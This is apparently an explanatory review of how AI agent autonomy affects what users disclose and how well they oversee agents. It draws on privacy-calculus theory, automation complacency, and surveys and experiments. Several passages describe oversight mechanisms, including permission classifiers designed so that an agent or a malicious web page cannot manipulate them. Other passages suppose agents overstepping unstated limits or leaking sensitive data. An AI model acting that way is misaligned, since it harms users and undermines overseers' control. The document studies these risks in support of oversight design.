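# Does giving AI agents more autonomy make users share less of the context that oversight needs?

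## What autonomy, context and oversight mean here

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The user who gives an agent a task also decides how much it may do before checking back. That choice may change how much the user tells the agent and how closely the user watches it. Both matter for oversight, because anyone who checks the agent's work has to know what the user wanted.

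Suppose a user asks an agent to rearrange a week of meetings so that Thursday is free for writing. Thursday's calendar has three internal calls and an entry that reads "R. Patel, 10:00". R. Patel is a hospital consultant whom the user has waited two months to see, but the user has not mentioned this. Scheduling is now an ordinary job for an agent. OpenAI says its "dots" can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

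An agent works in a loop, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until the job is done or it needs a person. In our example, that means reading the calendar, picking new times, sending invitations, reading the replies and trying again. At any step, the software can stop and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and its example is a user who lets Claude read the calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation. With that setting, our user would see a proposal to move R. Patel to Friday and would refuse it.

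Auto-approve is a setting that lets actions go ahead without an approval prompt. The message to the consultant's office is sent, and the user finds out afterwards or on the day. Such settings are becoming normal. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began starting in "auto mode" on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. In auto mode, most approvals come from a permission classifier, a model that reads a proposed action and decides whether it may go ahead without asking the user.

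The prompt about R. Patel would have given the user a chance to stop a mistake and to supply a fact they had not thought to give ("no, that's my doctor"). Auto-approve removes both chances.

### Autonomy, and the five roles of the user

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person's instruction or approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. Developers can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before every action. An agent that can only call a calculator still has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. Researchers can therefore vary autonomy while holding capability fixed. In ordinary use the two probably rise together, since people have reason to give more autonomy to agents that have served them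 well.

Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The table shows their example beside the week of meetings.

| Role of the user | What the user still tells the agent in Feng and colleagues' example | The same role in the week of meetings |
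|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of a report | The user moves each meeting, asks the agent for free slots, and skips R. Patel without a word |
| Collaborator (level 2) | The user edits the agent's draft plan, splits the tasks, decides what to do about a paywalled article, and can take over | The user strikes R. Patel from the plan |
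| Consultant (level 3) | The user comments on the plan and gives preferences when the agent asks, but cannot take over | The agent asks which meetings are hard to move, and the user answers |
| Approver (level 4) | The user lists beforehand which actions need approval, supplies passwords, and accepts or rejects what the agent has chosen | The user hears about R. Patel only if the list covers messages to outsiders, or if the agent judges the change consequential |
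| Observer (level 5) | The user makes the request, can read a log, and has an emergency off-switch | The user can read in the log that the appointment has moved |

Feng and colleagues put the richest and most frequent exchange between user and agent at level 2, with less at higher levels. Operators, at level 1, explain little because they do the planning themselves. A study that compares levels 1 and 2 could therefore find that autonomy increases what users say, while one that compares levels 2 and 4 could find the reverse.

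The way users give context also changes between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the final report. At level 4, it picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm, and a "yes" carries much less information than a description. Level 4 also shifts the task of giving context to the start, when the user has to foresee which actions will matter. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping by disengaged users as an open problem at this level. Some current products are roughly at level 4. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Muse as an agent that pursues ongoing goals through connected apps and asks permission to send messages or make purchases.

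The terms "consultant" and "collaborator" can be confusing because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and scales, includes a scale that uses them for roles of the AI rather than the user. On that scale, a consultant is an AI that acts only when a human calls on it, which is close to Feng and colleagues' level 1, where the user is the operator.

### Personal context and task context

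Disclosure means that a user gives context to an agent. Personal context is facts about the user that the agent may draw on, such as their calendar, health or finances. Task context is what the user says about the job: the goal, the limits, what is permitted and what counts as done. A user can protect a hospital appointment by sharing personal context ("I have a hospital appointment") or, just as well, by giving task context ("Leave ten o'clock on Thursday alone").

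*PiSAs* (2026), a test of how agents handle private information when they work for several people, uses this difference. An employee called Eli has a private note that reads "Oncology infusion appointment Tuesday 10–11". A scheduler needs only "Eli is unavailable Tuesday 10–11". Another note, about a difficult breakup, has no scheduling version because it doesn't affect the schedule. A user who says less about their health keeps more privacy and is no harder to serve or oversee, as long as they still state any limit it puts on the task.

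Unstated limits are a bigger worry. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and created versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. The paper uses "context" to mean inputs and working environment, so all three categories fall under task context. It tested five models in each of four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

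Some of that second drop comes from the study's design, since an agent can hardly follow a rule nobody has given it, and the researchers supplied tools that broke the rules. The contrast still matters for oversight because a missing goal tends to produce unfinished work, which anyone can see, while a missing limit produces finished work that contains a violation. For example, a rearranged week with R. Patel on Friday would look like a success.

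Users can give context at the start or as corrections while the work goes on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Often the user does not yet know the requirement. In the paper's running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. Many of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the shop charges customers twice. Only then does the user learn that "charge once" was a requirement, so they could not have included it in the first message, however willing they were to share context.

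In the same study, however, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later were ones the agent could have inferred from the project itself. If agents reliably made such inferences, having fewer corrections from users would do less harm. But a calendar entry with only a surname and a time records much less of what the user needs than a software project's code, tests and logs do.

### Context the agent fetches for itself

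Users can tell an agent less without giving it less information. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that a user connects an app by signing in to the account, reviewing the permissions the app requests and authorising them. That one authorisation can disclose years of email. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Developers can also instruct an agent to check the information it has before asking the user. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, the agent has a log of the user's activity and an instruction to settle open details from the log first, and to ask only about details that matter and that the log cannot settle. The user types less while the agent has more information, so the number of words the user types is a poor measure of the information available to the agent.

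Intentions are harder for an agent to look up. A calendar shows what the user has booked and a log shows what they did last month, but neither shows which meeting they would give up. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between gaps that an agent can fill by research and questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle". Wu and colleagues describe a case where looking up context works well, in which a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised to attend weeks earlier. The agent looks for a later departure and, if neither commitment can move, brings the conflict back to the user. This depends on the agent recognising the meeting as a promise, which it could not do from a calendar entry that read only "R. Patel, 10:00".

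An agent with access to email might find the hospital's letter and leave the appointment alone. It would then have health information that the user never chose to share with it, and it could pass that information on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests for this by asking an agent to send a colleague the day's busy times from a calendar that includes an oncology follow-up. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.7 sent the times without the entry titles, as the user would want.

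### Who oversees, and what they need to know

Oversight means that a person or software watches an agent's work and can correct or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term only for oversight by humans, and point out that agents that ask for approval make it harder to distinguish the user from the overseer. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), oversight depends on whether the reviewer can keep up with and understand the agent's decisions.

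The user is the overseer who knows who R. Patel is, but cannot see what the agent is about to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises the question "allow this action?" because the person cannot see what authority they are lending. It calls for a request that shows, among other things, the operation, its details, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced it. The user would save the appointment if asked "Move R. Patel from Thursday to Friday and email his office?" but not if asked only "Allow calendar update?"

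The user also has to judge whether the action fits the job. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. Participants weighed the action's fit with the task, its scope and risk, their familiarity with the agent and the environment it was running in. The researchers recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, an agent with write access to a calendar is allowed to move every entry in it, even if the user meant it to move only one.

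A software check, by contrast, can examine every action without tiring, but it has only the information about the user's wishes that its designers let through. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The designers remove the agent's own prose and whatever its tools return, so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page can manipulate the classifier's decisions. In the calendar example, this design would let the agent see the hospital's letter but hide it from the check. Fetched context can therefore make an agent better informed without informing its overseer, which still has only the user's own words as evidence of what the user wants.

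The third possible overseer is the employer, or the company that provides the agent. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) says the employer's concern is whether its own policy allows a particular action here and now. To judge this, the employer needs the policy, a record of what the agent did, and the name of the person on whose authority it acted. An employer could protect the R. Patel appointment by accident if it forbade agents to email outsiders. But it could not tell that moving the appointment was a mistake unless it knew about the hospital, which the user may have good reason to keep from an employer. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their autonomy, and that either the provider or the organisation that deploys the system may put the measures in place.

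### Three questions to test

Whether autonomy starves oversight of context is too broad a question to test in one go. It divides into three:

- Do users share less personal data with a more autonomous agent? The privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose when the benefit they expect outweighs the risk they perceive, bears on this one. Researchers can ask people what they would share, or record what they do share.
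- Do users give fewer instructions? The evidence lies in what they type: the goals and limits in the first message, and the corrections afterwards.
- Do users watch less? Automation complacency, the poorer monitoring of people who have come to expect an automated system to work, would predict so. The best measure is how many of the agent's errors they catch.

The answer can differ for personal data, instructions and attention. A user who connects a calendar and an inbox, types one line and leaves has shared more personal data than before, but has given little instruction and no attention. Instructions could even increase with autonomy, because someone about to leave an agent alone for a day has more reason to write a full page of limits than someone who plans to approve every step.

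## What theory predicts about disclosure and attention

Two bodies of theory, both older than AI agents, yield testable predictions about disclosure and attention. The privacy calculus came from research on shops and websites, and the best-known argument about monitoring concerns industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Neither implies that more autonomy must make users share less or watch less.

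### The privacy calculus

In 1977, Laufer and Wolfe described a "calculus of behavior" in which people weigh the possible consequences of revealing something about themselves. They were explaining disclosure offline, according to *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies of the theory. In *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (1999), Culnan and Armstrong examined the tension between companies' use of customer data and customers' privacy. In *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006), Dinev and Hart tested an extended version of the theory for online shopping by fitting a statistical model to answers from 369 people. Privacy concerns made people less willing to give the information required for a purchase, but trust in the internet and personal interest could together outweigh the risk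 they perceived.

In *Consumers' Privacy Calculus*, Beke, Eggers and colleagues (2022) define the calculus by how good or bad a person thinks each consequence of sharing data would be and how likely they think it is. In their example of car insurance priced on driving data, the driver is certain to get a discount, while a criminal might intercept their location data.

For an AI agent, one can write the theory as a rule. A user discloses an item of personal context when

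B(a) − q(a)H > 0

Here a is the agent's autonomy, B is the benefit the user expects from disclosing the item, q is the chance of misuse the user perceives, and H is the harm misuse would do. Misuse includes the agent passing the item to the wrong person by mistake. The rule is a simplification, since Beke and colleagues also attach probabilities to the benefits and count six kinds of consequences, including money, lost time and embarrassment.

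### Autonomy can raise both the benefit and the risk

Suppose the user who wants Thursday free for writing also picks up a child from school at three. An agent that only suggests new meeting times gains little from knowing about the pickup, because the user will reject a bad suggestion anyway. An agent that sends the invitations itself needs that information, so autonomy raises B.

Autonomy can also raise q. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents built on large language models (LLMs) may expose personal data when they act through real tools, for example by sending messages to particular people. Without approval prompts, the user cannot catch a leak before it happens.

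In the example below, more autonomy raises q from 0.05 to 0.2 and raises B from 4 to 6 for the first two items. The third item is the login for the office's room-booking system. Its B rises from 0.2 to 3 because the login is almost useless until the agent can book rooms. The units are arbitrary.

| Item | H | Value of disclosing, low autonomy | Value of disclosing, high autonomy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
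| The hospital appointment | 40 | 4 − 2 = +2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | The user now withholds it |
| The school run | 10 | 4 − 0.5 = +3.5 | 6 − 2 = +4 | The user still shares it, with more reason to |
| The room-booking login | 10 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 3 − 2 = +1 | The user now shares it |

The theory therefore predicts a change in which items people share, but it does not by itself settle whether autonomy increases or reduces disclosure. With these numbers, autonomy makes disclosing an item like the first two more attractive if H is below about 13 (the rise in B divided by the rise in q) and less attractive if H is above that. A study that only counts shared items could miss the change entirely, because in this example people stop sharing one item and start sharing another.

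However, users often can't choose which items to share, because connecting a calendar discloses everything in it. Suppose the calendar holds the hospital appointment and four entries like the school run. If the values of the entries add up, connecting the calendar is worth 16 at low autonomy and 14 at high autonomy, so the user connects it and discloses the appointment in both cases.

The rule also does little to explain why users would leave out task context. An instruction like "Leave ten o'clock on Thursday alone" reveals almost nothing, so H is close to zero and the user should be willing to give it at any level of autonomy. If users leave such limits out, it is more likely because writing them takes effort or because nobody asked.

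### Trust and perceived control

In the formula, q is the user's estimate of the chance of misuse, so it can change while the real risk stays the same. At high autonomy, the user in the example shares the hospital appointment if q is below 15%. If trust lowers q from 20% to 10%, the expected payoff from sharing rises from −2 to +2.

Li, Sarathy and Xu (2010), in *Understanding Situational Online Information Disclosure as a Privacy Calculus*, examined where such beliefs come from, using an unfamiliar website that sold an internet fax service. They distinguished the belief that a company will protect one's data from the loss one expects from handing it over, and proposed that both depend on whether the request seems relevant. A monetary reward could make people less willing to disclose when the requested information had little to do with the purchase. By the same logic, a scheduling agent that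 asks about the user's health may put them off, even if a good schedule depends on the answer.

Perceived control probably lowers q too. In *Information privacy and correlates*, Dinev, Xu and colleagues (2013) treat perceived control and perceived risk as the two factors that shape how private people feel their information is. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people felt more in control of an agent that asked only when it detected a risk than of one that asked every time. If that holds generally, perceived control doesn't fall steadily as autonomy rises, and q could be lowest at a middle level of autonomy.

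Dinev and colleagues also found that perceived risk depends partly on perceived benefit, but the formula treats B and q as separate. An agent may seem safer simply because it is very useful. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe how people may come to trust an agent that talks like a person and confide in it as they would in a friend, although the company behind it can store what they say indefinitely. Both effects would lead users to share more than the real risk warrants.

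Register and colleagues also draw on a rival theory, contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on the norms of its setting: who sends what, about whom, to whom and under what rule. On this view, the user may be happy for the agent to know about the hospital but unwilling for a colleague to know, however small the chance of harm. Autonomy then matters because the agent picks the recipient instead of the user. A survey question about whether people would "share health data with an agent" leaves this out unless it also specifies where the data may go next.

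### The gap between concern and behaviour

The main objection to the privacy calculus is that people's stated concerns often fail to predict what they do. In 2001 Barry Brown of Hewlett Packard Laboratories observed that internet users who said they worried about privacy gave it up for rewards as small as supermarket loyalty points. Brown called this "something of a 'privacy paradox'", as Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh recount in *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right* (2022). If the paradox is real, users could tell researchers that autonomous agents worry them and still connect their inboxes to those agents.

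People who are worried about privacy may still disclose information because the benefit outweighs their concern. Beke and colleagues argue that the usual measures of concern largely ignore benefits. Kezer and colleagues examined benefits and concerns together in three datasets of 344, 561 and 1,131 people. In all three, people disclosed more about themselves online when the benefits they expected exceeded their concerns.

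In two of the three, people also disclosed more when benefits and concerns were both high than when both were low. This does not fit the formula, in which equal increases on the two sides cancel out, and suggests that benefits affect disclosure more than risks do. Since autonomy may well raise both, the result favours the prediction that people will share more with autonomous agents, though it comes from ordinary online disclosure rather than disclosure to agents.

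The other reply is that a general question about privacy poorly predicts a specific act, such as connecting a work calendar. Peng and colleagues sorted studies by whether their measures of cost and disclosure concerned the same aspect of privacy. The measures were mismatched in 66% of the studies that found no significant link between cost and disclosure, and in 32% of the studies that found one. Mismatch looks like a large part of the problem, but about a third of the studies that found no link had matching measures.

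These replies show that perceived risks and benefits are related to disclosure, but not that people weigh one against the other. Privacy concern is also only weakly related to disclosure. Kezer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a correlation of −0.13, so differences in concern account for less than 2% of the variation in disclosure. Most studies in the field survey people only once, so they cannot show whether people's attitudes came before their disclosure or after it.

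Critics of the theory say that people rely on habit, emotion and mental shortcuts. One shortcut that Kezer and colleagues list, the preference for leaving things as they are, is particularly relevant here. A user who connected an inbox when the agent asked before every step may leave it connected after switching to auto-approve, even if they would refuse to connect it now. People asked to decide afresh in an experiment would then appear more cautious than long-standing users do in their records. *Balancing Value and Control* (Li and Menard, 2025) proposes a study of autonomous agents that would compare stated willingness with choices in a real task.

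### When checking pays

A similar rule covers attention. Checking an action pays when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose a mistaken calendar change takes 60 minutes to fix, a user who checks a change spots a mistake half the time, and checking takes one minute. At an error rate of 10%, each check saves 0.1 × 60 × 0.5 = 3 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. The table shows what happens as the agent improves, for a user who follows the rule exactly.

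| Error rate | Average saving per check | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 minutes | Yes | 5 |
| 4% | 1.2 minutes | Yes | 2 |
| 3% | 0.9 minutes | No | 3 |
| 1% | 0.3 minutes | No | 1 |

So a fall in checking isn't in itself a failure of oversight. A user who doesn't check an agent with a 1% error rate suffers fewer errors than one who carefully checks an agent with a 10% error rate. But at intermediate error rates, a better agent can lead to worse results. When the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, the user stops checking and more errors get through. The user still comes out ahead because they save 100 minutes of checking. Other people may not if the errors affect them, and a user who follows this rule counts those losses only if they care about them.

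The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If losing the R. Patel appointment would be as bad as losing 600 minutes, checking that one change is worthwhile even at a 1% error rate, because it saves a net three minutes on average. A sensible user of a reliable agent would skip most checks but still check the changes where an error would do the most harm.

Automation complacency means checking less than this rule requires. A user who lets routine changes through unchecked when their error rate is 1% is following the rule. A user who also lets the hospital change through unchecked is complacent, provided they could have known what was at stake. Missed errors alone do not prove complacency, since in this example even someone who checks everything misses half of the errors. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes Moray and Inagaki, who object to the word for a related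 reason, which is that people who use it are blaming the operator for failing to detect signals.

Researchers need a standard of good checking before they can call anyone complacent, and the right standard depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents one for a flight simulation in which people ran several tasks and a computer ran one. The best way to divide attention in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was, contrary to the simple rule that it should. People with highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

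The rule also assumes that the user knows the error rate. People learn it by checking, so a user who has stopped checking has no way to notice that an update has made the agent worse, or that the agent can't do a new kind of task.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The rule so far treats the chance of catching an error as fixed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think that automation reduces that chance. The paper is about process plants, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for problems.

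Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Monitoring is hard because so little happens. She cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour, and adds that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

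Taking over is also hard, because someone who has only been monitoring lacks a picture of the plant's current state when the alarm sounds. Operators who ran plants by hand had that picture, and would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build it. The skills of someone who only monitors also fade from lack of use, yet an unusual fault calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

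A further problem arises when a computer is used because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator cannot check its decisions in detail and can only judge, without a firm basis, whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task."

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and say that the same decline is under way among their users. The comparison is close for some work. A programmer who has not read the code for a month will need longer to review a change and will probably miss more errors. If the chance of catching an error falls from 50% to 10%, checking the hospital change saves only 0.6 minutes on average, which is less time than the check takes. The user can then follow the rule perfectly and still leave the appointment unchecked, because long reliance on the agent has made them poor at checking.

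The comparison is weaker when the question is what the user wants. Users don't need practice to remember who R. Patel is, and the agent has no better way to decide whether the appointment matters. Oversight of whether the agent does what the user wants should therefore decline less than oversight of technical quality, as long as the user sees the decision.

### Fewer stops, and fuller instructions at the start

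The more often an agent stops, the more chances the user has to add context. In a task of 20 actions, a user who approves each one has 20 chances. Under risk-contingent autonomy, in which the agent hands the decision back only when it detects a risk, the user might have three. Under full autonomy, the user has none after the first message unless the software allows interruptions. In Zhang and colleagues' fully autonomous condition, people could only watch.

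Users may share as much context with fewer prompts if they add something more often when prompted. If users add a fact at one prompt in 20, then 20 prompts produce one fact. Three prompts produce the same if users add a fact at one in three, which is plausible if the agent stops at the right moments. Frequent prompts may also wear users down. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they are approving.

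It also matters what makes an agent stop. Zhang and colleagues' risk-contingent agent held back a message when a second model found potentially sensitive information in it. An agent with that trigger would stop before telling a colleague about the hospital, but it might move the appointment to Friday without stopping, because "Could we meet on Friday instead?" contains nothing sensitive.

On the other hand, users who expect no later stop may write fuller instructions at the start. Writing a limit into the first message pays when

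chance the agent would otherwise break it × loss × chance that no later stop prevents it > effort of writing it

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking an unstated limit, which would lose the user 60 minutes, and the limit takes one minute to write. If the user will approve every action and expects to catch 90% of such mistakes, writing the limit saves 0.05 × 60 × 0.1 = 0.3 minutes on average, so they leave it out. If the agent won't stop for approval, writing the limit saves three minutes on average, so they include it. Companies may encourage users to state limits at the start. Mitchell and colleagues describe Anthropic's approach to user control as relying on "front-loaded input" and the agent's own requests for help.

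Fuller opening messages can only partly make up for lost stops, for two reasons. Users can only write down what they already know, so they would leave out requirements like "charge once" in the payment example. They may also expect a capable agent to work out the limit without being told. If the agent's capability cuts the chance of a violation from 5% to 1%, writing the limit saves only 0.6 minutes and is no longer worth the effort. Because capability and autonomy tend to rise together, opening messages could get shorter as autonomy rises even if autonomy itself makes them longer.

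The predictions below therefore hold capability fixed, except where the table mentions a more reliable agent or long use.

| Source of the prediction | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy calculus | With more autonomy, users withhold the most harmful items but share harmless, useful ones as much as before or more | Users cut back on harmless and harmful items alike |
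| Trust and perceived control | At the same level of autonomy, users who feel more in control share more personal data | A change in perceived control leaves sharing unchanged |
| Fewer stops | With more autonomy, users add less task context after the first message | Users add as much at a few stops, or by interrupting, as they do when they approve every action |
| Fuller openings | With more autonomy, first messages state more goals and limits | First messages state the same number or fewer |
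| Rule for when checking pays | With a more reliable agent, users check less but go on checking costly actions | Checking stays the same as reliability rises, or falls as much for costly actions as for cheap ones |
| Automation complacency | Users of a reliable agent skip checks that would have paid | Users make the checks that pay, and skip only the others |
| Bainbridge's argument | After long use, users catch fewer technical errors even when they look | Long-term users who look catch as many as people who do the work themselves |

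## Surveys and scenario experiments on willingness to disclose

Researchers have mostly tested whether autonomy affects disclosure by asking people what they would share, either in a questionnaire or in response to an imagined situation. The results are mixed, largely because the studies define autonomy differently.

### People who think of AI as autonomous

Niu and Mazhar (2026), in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, surveyed 1,034 people in China who used text-based systems such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements measured perceived autonomy: that generative AI can "sense its environment and perform tasks without external guidance", can "independently develop plans to accomplish assigned tasks", can "execute actions in its environment without needing external control", and is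 "capable and efficient in completing tasks on its own". Four others measured the intention to disclose, for example by sharing sensitive data to get a personalised service or volunteering extra information.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much of an association operates through other variables. The coefficients are in standard deviations.

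| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy to intention to disclose, directly | 0.160 |
| Perceived autonomy to trust | 0.215 |
| Trust to intention to disclose | 0.095 |
| Perceived autonomy to privacy concern | −0.322 |
| Privacy concern to intention to disclose | −0.541 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives 0.020 through trust and 0.174 through privacy concern. Adding the direct path brings the total to 0.354. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived autonomy would score about a third of a point higher on the five-point disclosure scale. About half of that association runs through lower privacy concern, and very little through trust.

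Niu and Mazhar predicted the negative path from autonomy to privacy concern, even though an agent that acts alone has more chances to leak data. They argue that people take autonomy as a sign of competence and expect a competent system to handle their data safely. They add that people in collectivist cultures may find autonomy reassuring. The wording of the questions makes the first explanation plausible, because "capable and efficient" describes ability at least as much as independence. None of the four statements mentions acting in the user's accounts or skipping approval, so a respondent could agree with all of them without ever having let an AI send an email.

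The survey also cannot establish the direction of cause, because the researchers collected all the answers over two days in January 2025. People who worry little about privacy may simply use AI more and see it do more by itself. It is also unclear whether the survey measured privacy concern and intention to disclose as separate things. Their correlation was −0.73, far stronger than the −0.13 in the meta-analysis that Kezer and colleagues cite. One of the statements used to measure concern was that the respondent often thinks twice before giving personal information to these platforms, which is close to a statement about disclosure itself. That overlap probably explains part of the model's largest coefficient. The sample was also young and highly educated, with 84% in their twenties or thirties and 90% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

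### Kiosks, apps and robots

An experiment can avoid the problem of prior attitudes by randomly assigning people to different machines. Rohden, Silveira Netto and Espartel did this with shop technology in *Autonomous technology in the marketplace* (2025). Self-determination theory holds that people have three psychological needs, which are to feel competent, free in their choices and connected to others. The researchers expected a more autonomous machine to weaken all three feelings, which would then make shoppers enjoy the machine less, see more risk in it and be less willing to share personal information.

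Of the 809 participants, 251 answered a survey about a smart mirror with facial recognition and 111 were students in a pretest. The two experiments had 218 and 229 participants from an online panel in the UK. Participants looked at a picture, read a description and answered on seven-point scales.

| Link in the chain | Kiosk or robot in a clothes shop (218 people) | App or robot in a wine shop (229 people) |
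|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the machine to psychological needs | People felt less competent with the robot, but no less free or connected | People felt less competent with the robot, but did not rate it as more autonomous |
| Psychological needs to enjoyment | Held for all three, though weakly for connection | Held for competence and freedom only |
| More enjoyment to less perceived risk | Held (−0.29) | Held (−0.28) |
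| More perceived risk to less willingness to disclose | Held (−0.51) | Held (−0.40) |
| Average willingness to disclose | 2.70 for the kiosk, 3.29 for the robot | 3.82 for the app, 3.31 for the robot |

In the clothes shop, the chain worked roughly as expected, with the robot making people feel less competent and so very slightly less willing to disclose (−0.05). Separately from this chain, the robot raised willingness by 0.58 points, so people were more willing overall to disclose to the more autonomous machine. Rohden and colleagues suggest that people may expect more personal service from such technology. They also warn that studies that ignore the intermediate steps could get conflicting results.

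However, people did not see even the robot as very autonomous. On a scale where 7 meant the machine did the task without the user, they rated the robot 2.90 and the kiosk 2.00.

The result reversed in the wine shop. Autonomy cannot explain the reversal, because people rated the robot and the app as about equally autonomous (3.50 and 3.68). Those ratings are odd, since the robot was described as able to choose the best wines and help with the purchase, while app users found and bought the wine themselves. The robot could have put people off for other reasons, such as having a body, requiring them to talk to it in a shop, and being something few of them have used.

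The wine-shop data also contain a result close to Niu and Mazhar's. Whichever machine they saw, people who rated it as more autonomous were somewhat more willing to disclose (a correlation of 0.22). They also felt more competent, though the first link in the chain predicts that they would feel less competent.

The later links, between enjoyment, risk and willingness, held in both experiments. But the researchers assigned people to machines and not to levels of enjoyment, so these links are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, as in the Chinese survey.

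### Telling an agent, and letting it tell others

Talking to an agent may reduce disclosure whether or not the agent is autonomous. Ivchenko's (2025) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The antecedents and moderators of online privacy disclosure perceptions and behaviours*, reports an online experiment with 3,176 people. They were less willing to disclose sensitive information to a service agent than through formats such as a web form, in both single and repeated encounters. The agents were AI systems, humans or teams of both, so the effect cannot be attributed to machine autonomy. One possible reason is that a person or chatbot, unlike a form, seems to react to what people tell it. An experiment to isolate the effect of autonomy would have to compare AI agents that differ only in what they may do on their own.

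In another set of experiments in the thesis, with 2,776 participants, time pressure also reduced how much sensitive information people disclosed. A user who answers an approval prompt in a hurry may therefore leave out a personal fact they could have added.

Agents also pass information on to others, which people may judge differently from telling the agent in the first place. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people in the United States using 60 situations in which someone breaks ordinary privacy norms by sharing private information. In one, a person messages a mutual friend about the new daily routine of Emily, a survivor of domestic violence. Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and kept it throughout. Three of the six groups judged messages that a human sender might write, while the other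 three judged messages that the sender's AI assistant would send automatically.

Each participant saw ten situations, each with nine versions of a message, and accepted or rejected each version. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The least revealing version in Emily's case was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogs and the organisation whose meeting she attended.

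Delegation to an AI had no statistically significant effect on acceptance overall. The estimated effect was close to zero for information about other people. The estimate for the sender's own information was less precise and is compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about two-thirds in the odds of acceptance. A larger study might well find an overall effect for the sender's own information.

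Delegation did change people's tolerance of identifying details. When senders judged messages about themselves, delegation reduced their acceptance of fully identified messages by about 24 percentage points, except for very detailed messages, where the change was not significant. Recipients also became less accepting of fully identified messages, by 28 to 30 points when the message was about the sender and by 13 to 15 points when it was about someone else. They became 14 to 16 points more accepting of detailed messages about an unnamed third person. People whose information someone else was sharing showed no significant change for any version of the message.

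This resembles the privacy calculus prediction that autonomy changes which items people share more than how much they share. But the breakdown by role was exploratory, and the messages about the sender are hard to interpret. Someone who sends a Messenger message is usually identifiable anyway, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In one situation, the fully identified version began with "Jane here", while the partly identified one used "I". Some senders may have disliked an AI introducing itself as them, which is a worry more about impersonation than privacy.

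The comparison also changes two things at once, because the AI both writes the message and sends it without approval. A third group, in which the AI drafts the message and the sender approves it, would show how much of the shift comes from autonomy.

### Email, files and payments

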